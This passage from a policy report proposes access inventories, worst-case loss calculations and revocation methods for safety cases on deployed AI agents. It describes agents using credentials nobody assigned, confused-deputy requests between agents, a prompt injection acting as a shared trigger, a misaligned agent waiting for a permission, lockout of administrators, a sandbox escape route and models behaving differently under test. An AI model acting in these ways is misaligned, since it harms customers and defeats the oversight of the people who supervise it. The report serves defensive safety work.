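This sequence of steps is a proposal of this report, not an established method. Some of the steps have published precedents. Buhl and colleagues include the conditions of use in a safety case's scope, the EU code calls for developers to describe their models' affordances, and Anthropic lists circumstances that would cast doubt on its assessments. This report proposes the classes, the entry for reachable credentials and the calculations below.

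### What to record

A class should group deployments that could do similar damage. Grouping customers by industry would be easier, but it would put a bank's agent that summarises the news in the same class as one that pays invoices. A deployment that could cause serious harm by itself needs its own class.

The entries should describe what the agent's accounts actually allow rather than its written limits, because rogue traders lost far more than their written limits permitted. Somebody also has to search for credentials that the agent can reach from the machine it runs on, since agents in the 2026 incidents used logins that nobody had assigned to them.

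Reachable access should also include what an agent can get other agents to do. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "confused deputy" failure, in which an agent without a permission asks another agent that has it, and the second agent mistakes the request for a legitimate instruction. Language models are especially prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever sends a prompt. For example, a company's scheduling agent may not be able to make payments but may be able to message an agent that can. Unless the second agent checks who authorised each payment, the inventory should list payments as reachable for the scheduling agent.

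Reid and colleagues recommend such a check before every privileged action, and narrower permissions each time one agent hands work to another. Tomašev and colleagues propose the same narrowing and also "meta-permissions", rules about the permissions an agent may pass on. Neither group tested these controls. Reid and colleagues compiled theirs for the Australian government from existing research, and Tomašev and colleagues offer a design for others to build.

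A developer can't fill in most of the entries itself, because it can't see what its customers grant. Reid and colleagues treat this as a general problem when agents work across organisations, since each company can see only its own logs, accounts and monitoring. A customer could report a band, such as "up to $5,000 a month", and say whether the agent can delete live data, without handing over a map of its systems. The developer could assign the highest band to every customer that doesn't answer.

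A survey of some customers would give a fair estimate of how much money they have granted to agents, but it could easily miss rare and powerful permissions. If a developer asks 200 of its 10,000 customers and none has given an agent administrator rights over a large system, the true share could still be as high as 1.5 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), or 150 customers. The developer's contracts could require customers to notify it when they grant any of a short list of such permissions. Some customers would forget, so the safety case should state how much it depends on these notices.

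No developer can add up the access that its competitors' customers have granted. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a registry of approved safety cases that oversight bodies could use to compare systems and trace changes. Their proposal covers safety cases in general, but if the cases recorded granted access, an overseer could use the registry to add it up across developers.

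### The worst use before somebody stops it

This estimate assumes that the agent misuses its access as harmfully as its skills allow. For money, the most it can spend is

min(M, d × t),

where M is what remains of its monthly limit, d is its daily limit, and t is the number of days until its access ends. The time has to cover noticing the problem, deciding to act, and getting every service to refuse the agent. A deployer could measure it with a drill, by having a test agent misbehave without warning the staff.

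Permissions often have no equivalent of a daily limit. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so revoking access faster would not have saved the data. The entry for a permission should therefore describe the worst single action it allows and whether anyone could undo that action. For a crypto wallet that nobody can revoke, t has no upper limit, so the safety case should count the whole balance.

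Revoking a login may also leave some of the agent's authority in place. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a controller cancels a task, receives confirmation, revokes the token that started the task and sees the program exit. But a queue elsewhere has already accepted a message from the task, and a remote worker program can still act on a reservation the task made. Shutting down the worker would prevent this, but might also interrupt legitimate work it is doing under somebody else's authority.

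Zhu and Wang's solution starts with the original grant, from which the agent's other permissions derive. Retiring that grant in a central record stops anyone from issuing new permissions under it. Each service then installs a "fence", a point after which it refuses any action that depends on the retired grant. The services also have to account for everything they accepted before the fence and for messages still in transit. A worker with separate permission from someone else may continue under that permission alone. The system confirms that the agent's authority has ended only when all this evidence is complete. Otherwise, it reports the result as indeterminate, no matter how much time has passed.

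In Zhu and Wang's tests, the software produced the expected outcome in all 17 cases. An action the agent had already scheduled still went through when they only cancelled the task, or retired the grant without installing fences, but retiring the grant and installing the fences stopped it. A separate checking program accepted the records of all 17 runs and rejected 44 altered versions. No outside provider took part, so the tests don't show that banks or cloud companies would install the fences. The method also can't reverse an action that a service has already accepted, or provide assurance about a service that supplies no reliable evidence.

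Sub-agents cause a similar delay because they may keep running after someone has stopped the agent that launched them. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal down the chain, limiting the number of sub-agents, and giving each one an expiry time. An expiry time is especially useful for the estimate because it sets a maximum for t even if nobody notices the problem.

Tomašev and colleagues make two proposals, which are also untested. A monitoring system would automatically cancel tokens along the whole chain when it detects suspicious behaviour, and agents would hold high-stakes permissions only while a task needs them. If each agent needs a permission for 15 minutes a day, and these periods are spread evenly across the day, only about 1 per cent of the agents have it at any moment. Most would therefore lack it if they all suddenly failed in the same way, although a misaligned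 agent could wait until it had the permission.

### Adding up when agents fail together

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 10,000 deployments of a shopping assistant, each with a monthly spending limit of $5,000, so customers have given the assistants access to up to $50 million a month. The amount at risk depends mainly on how many assistants fail at the same time.

| Assumption | Assistants that fail | Most each can spend | Total exposed |
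|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent fail independently | 10 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| A shared trigger affects 20 per cent | 2,000 | $5,000 | $10 million |
| The same trigger, with a $500 daily limit and revocation the same day | 2,000 | $500 | $1 million |
| The same trigger and daily limit, with revocation after three days | 2,000 | $1,500 | $3 million |
| The same trigger and daily limit, with revocation after ten days | 2,000 | $5,000 | $10 million |
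| Every assistant fails and nobody intervenes | 10,000 | $5,000 | $50 million |

The shared trigger exposes 200 times as much money as the independent failures. It might be a hidden instruction on a popular shopping site, or a model update with a fault that appears on a particular date. The daily limit and quick revocation together reduce the loss by a factor of ten, but the daily limit stops helping after ten days, because the assistants can reach their monthly limit by then. Even with revocation within hours, the loss could exceed $1 million. If the trigger comes shortly before midnight, the assistants can use two days' limits and spend $2 million. If they had scheduled payments for the next four days, and revocation missed those payments, a $1 million loss would become $5 million.

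An average failure rate can't distinguish the first two rows. If the assistants fail independently, about ten fail each month, and more than 20 fail in only about one month in 600. In the second case, the assistants fail only if the shared trigger occurs, which has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each month. An assistant still has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in any month, and the average monthly loss is still $50,000. But the loss in any month is either zero or $10 million, and there is a 94 per cent chance that a year will pass without a failure. A developer that relied on a year of clean reports would probably conclude that the second situation was safer.

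Little evidence supports choosing 20 per cent over another figure. In the Hugging Face attack, over 90 per cent of the agents already active on the message board joined in, but those agents were talking to each other and had similar tasks. Customers' assistants usually don't talk to each other or have similar tasks.

Using models from several developers might reduce the correlation, though perhaps less than one would hope. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models which found that when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement may be chance, and a wrong answer on a test is very different from misuse of a payment card.

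They also describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and a Claude model created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

Given this uncertainty, a safety case should show the total for several rates of shared failure and justify ruling out the higher ones. Sometimes it won't need to rule out any. Even if every assistant in the example failed, the $50 million would be a twentieth of the $1 billion that counts as a catastrophe under the California and New York laws. It would take 200,000 such deployments for the monthly limits alone to add up to $1 billion.

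Tomašev and colleagues suggest a similar step, in which organisations write their permission rules as code so that they can check before deployment whether the combined effect of many grants stays within safe bounds. An organisation could do this for its own agents, but it would need information from other organisations to include their agents.

### One agent with administrator rights

Another hypothetical deployment is an agent that runs a cloud provider's systems with administrator rights. It has no money to spend, so adding it leaves the total at $50 million.

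| Entry | Each shopping assistant | The cloud agent |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $5,000 a month | None |
| Computing power | Enough to run the assistant | The provider's spare machines |
| Permissions | Pay shops and send emails | Create, change or delete any customer's machines |
| Reachable credentials | Passwords in the user's inbox | Keys that customers store with the provider |
| Who can stop it | The bank or the user | Another administrator, unless the agent has locked them out |

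The provider could estimate the dollar cost of losing its customers' machines, but that figure would be unrelated to a spending limit. It would also omit some of the most important consequences, such as delayed treatment if a customer is a hospital, or the possibility that the agent reaches model weights if a customer is an AI company.

The cloud agent's access also changes the entries for other deployments. Suppose 3,000 of the shopping assistants run on this provider's machines, along with the software that enforces their $500 daily limits. The cloud agent could remove those limits and use the assistants' credentials, which would expose up to $15 million even if every assistant behaved perfectly. Adding the deployments together leaves out this exposure because it assumes that each one's limit holds regardless of what the others do.

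*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) compares permissions without converting them to dollars. It counts a set of permissions A as no more permissive than a set B, written A ⪯ B, only if this is true in every respect, which means that B allows every action that A allows. An assistant that can spend $200 at approved shops ranks below one that can spend $5,000 at the same shops. But the shopping assistant and the cloud agent can't be ranked, because each can do something that the other can't.

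A safety case could therefore give separate totals for money and computing power, and a separate argument for each permission that could cause serious harm on its own. For the cloud agent, that argument would depend mostly on how likely that agent is to fail. If it has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each month, it has about a 1.2 per cent chance of failing within a year. With 20 such agents failing independently, there is about a 21 per cent chance that at least one fails within the year. Most people would find that risk unacceptable, although the same failure rate among shopping assistants costs only $50,000 a month.

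### When the inventory goes out of date

If 1 per cent of deployments gain a new permission each week, and the developer updates its inventory every 13 weeks, about 12 per cent of the entries will be wrong by the next update. With weekly updates, no more than about 1 per cent would ever be wrong.

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, proposes to measure this kind of delay as "invalidation latency", roughly how long people keep relying on an assumption after it stops being true. He also wants organisations to keep a register of what they don't know and to make somebody responsible for the remaining uncertainty. An access inventory might record, for example, that nobody has checked whether a support agent's database account can delete records. Dykstra's work is conceptual, and he illustrates it with running examples such as a coding agent and an update to an insulin delivery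 system.

Lee and colleagues point out that a company's AI application often depends on another company's model, which may change without notice. A traditional safety case assumes that the system stays as it was when the assessors approved it. The conditions that void an access-based case should therefore include a new model version as well as changes in access. In the shopping example, the developer might also reopen the case if the number of deployments doubled, if any customer raised the monthly limit above $5,000, or if a drill showed that revoking access took three days instead of one.

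When a document is voided, the agents it covers keep their access until somebody revokes it. Shajari's system links an agent's access to the safety evidence. It checks whether each piece of evidence is still valid and whether it applies to current conditions. After a model update, for example, a test report on the old model is still valid but may not apply to the new one. When a claim loses its supporting evidence, the system reduces the agent's permissions according to a policy people set in advance. It also gives the permissions a new version number, and a gateway refuses any action approved under an earlier version.

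Shajari tested this with a trading program connected to a simulated broker. At first the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000. When the market moved into conditions that the evidence didn't cover, the system cut the limit to $1,000 and ended live trading. The agent could then only propose practice trades for a person to approve. It regained its permissions when the market returned to conditions that the evidence covered. In another test, the gateway refused an order that the system had approved before reducing the agent's permissions. Changing the dashboard's colour theme left the agent's permissions unchanged, as Shajari intended.

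He also ran two policies on the same evidence. The cautious one reduced the limit to $1,000 and ruled out live trading, while the more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. So somebody still has to decide how much access a given amount of evidence justifies, and two customers could reasonably decide differently.

The tests covered one kind of work, in a prototype that Shajari built on an open-source trading project. They didn't include a real broker, an order already on its way when the permissions changed, or the detection of an agent's misbehaviour. The system also responds only to changes that somebody has linked to the evidence. If an engineer left an administrator's password in a shared folder, the access within the agent's reach would grow without any change to its official permissions.

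If permissions were reduced automatically, a model update that made the evidence for 10,000 deployments inapplicable would cause all of them to lose permissions on the same day. Customers who relied on their agents would object, and the developer might be tempted to declare that the old evidence still applied. Updating a few hundred deployments at a time would reduce that pressure and give the developer time to collect new evidence.

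### Whether it is still an inability argument

Counting granted access often turns an inability argument into a control argument. If the conclusion depends on a daily limit or same-day revocation, the developer has to show that those controls work. But if the harm would take more resources than the agents have and could obtain in total, even with nobody intervening, the argument is still about inability in that setting. A monthly card limit is a borderline case, because it both measures what the customer has granted and restricts what the agent can do.

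Whether a safety case rests on inability or on controls determines who has to maintain it. An inability argument needs new tests when the model changes, while a control argument can fail whenever a customer loosens a limit. An inability argument is hardly possible for the cloud agent, since deleting a machine takes a single command. Its safety case would have to rely on controls or on evidence that the model wouldn't misuse its access.

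In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases covering containment and monitoring. Both belong to a control argument, and both need the kind of information in the inventory. To show that a sandbox contains an agent, a developer has to know what the agent can reach from inside it. The package store in OpenAI's sandbox, for example, turned out to give a route to the internet. Monitoring affects t, the time before somebody stops the agent. A developer can arrange containment and monitoring for the agents it runs itself, but it would need its customers' cooperation to make the same case for the agents they run.

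### Assuming generous access instead

A developer could avoid much of this record-keeping by assuming that customers will grant broad access. It could give a test agent $100,000, a large cloud account and administrator rights in a simulated company, instruct it to cause the harm, and see how far it gets. If the agent fails even after serious elicitation, the developer doesn't need to know exactly what each customer has granted. The result would also stay valid when customers change permissions, as long as the new permissions stay within what the test allowed. Such a test fits Clymer and colleagues' definition of inability better than one in which the agent starts with nothing.

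The drawback is that capable models will often succeed. In Balesni and colleagues' hypothetical example, the agent could poison training data about half the time with only the access its job required. A developer that gets such a result learns that it needs another argument, but not which customers are at risk or how much they could lose. The developer would also have to decide what counts as generous. A figure that is too low would leave out the customers who matter most, while one high enough to cover the cloud agent would make almost any model fail the test. The model might also recognise that the simulated company is a test and behave differently there.

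The two approaches work better together. A developer could test the model with generous access for each class of deployment and treat that access as a ceiling. The result would cover, under Shajari's ordering, any customer whose grant is no more permissive in any respect, provided the test also included the credentials within the model's reach. Customers would then have to report only whether they had exceeded the ceiling, which is much easier than listing all the access they had granted. The developer would still need to count deployments, because a test of one shopping assistant with $100,000 provides little evidence about 2,000 assistants with $5,000 each.
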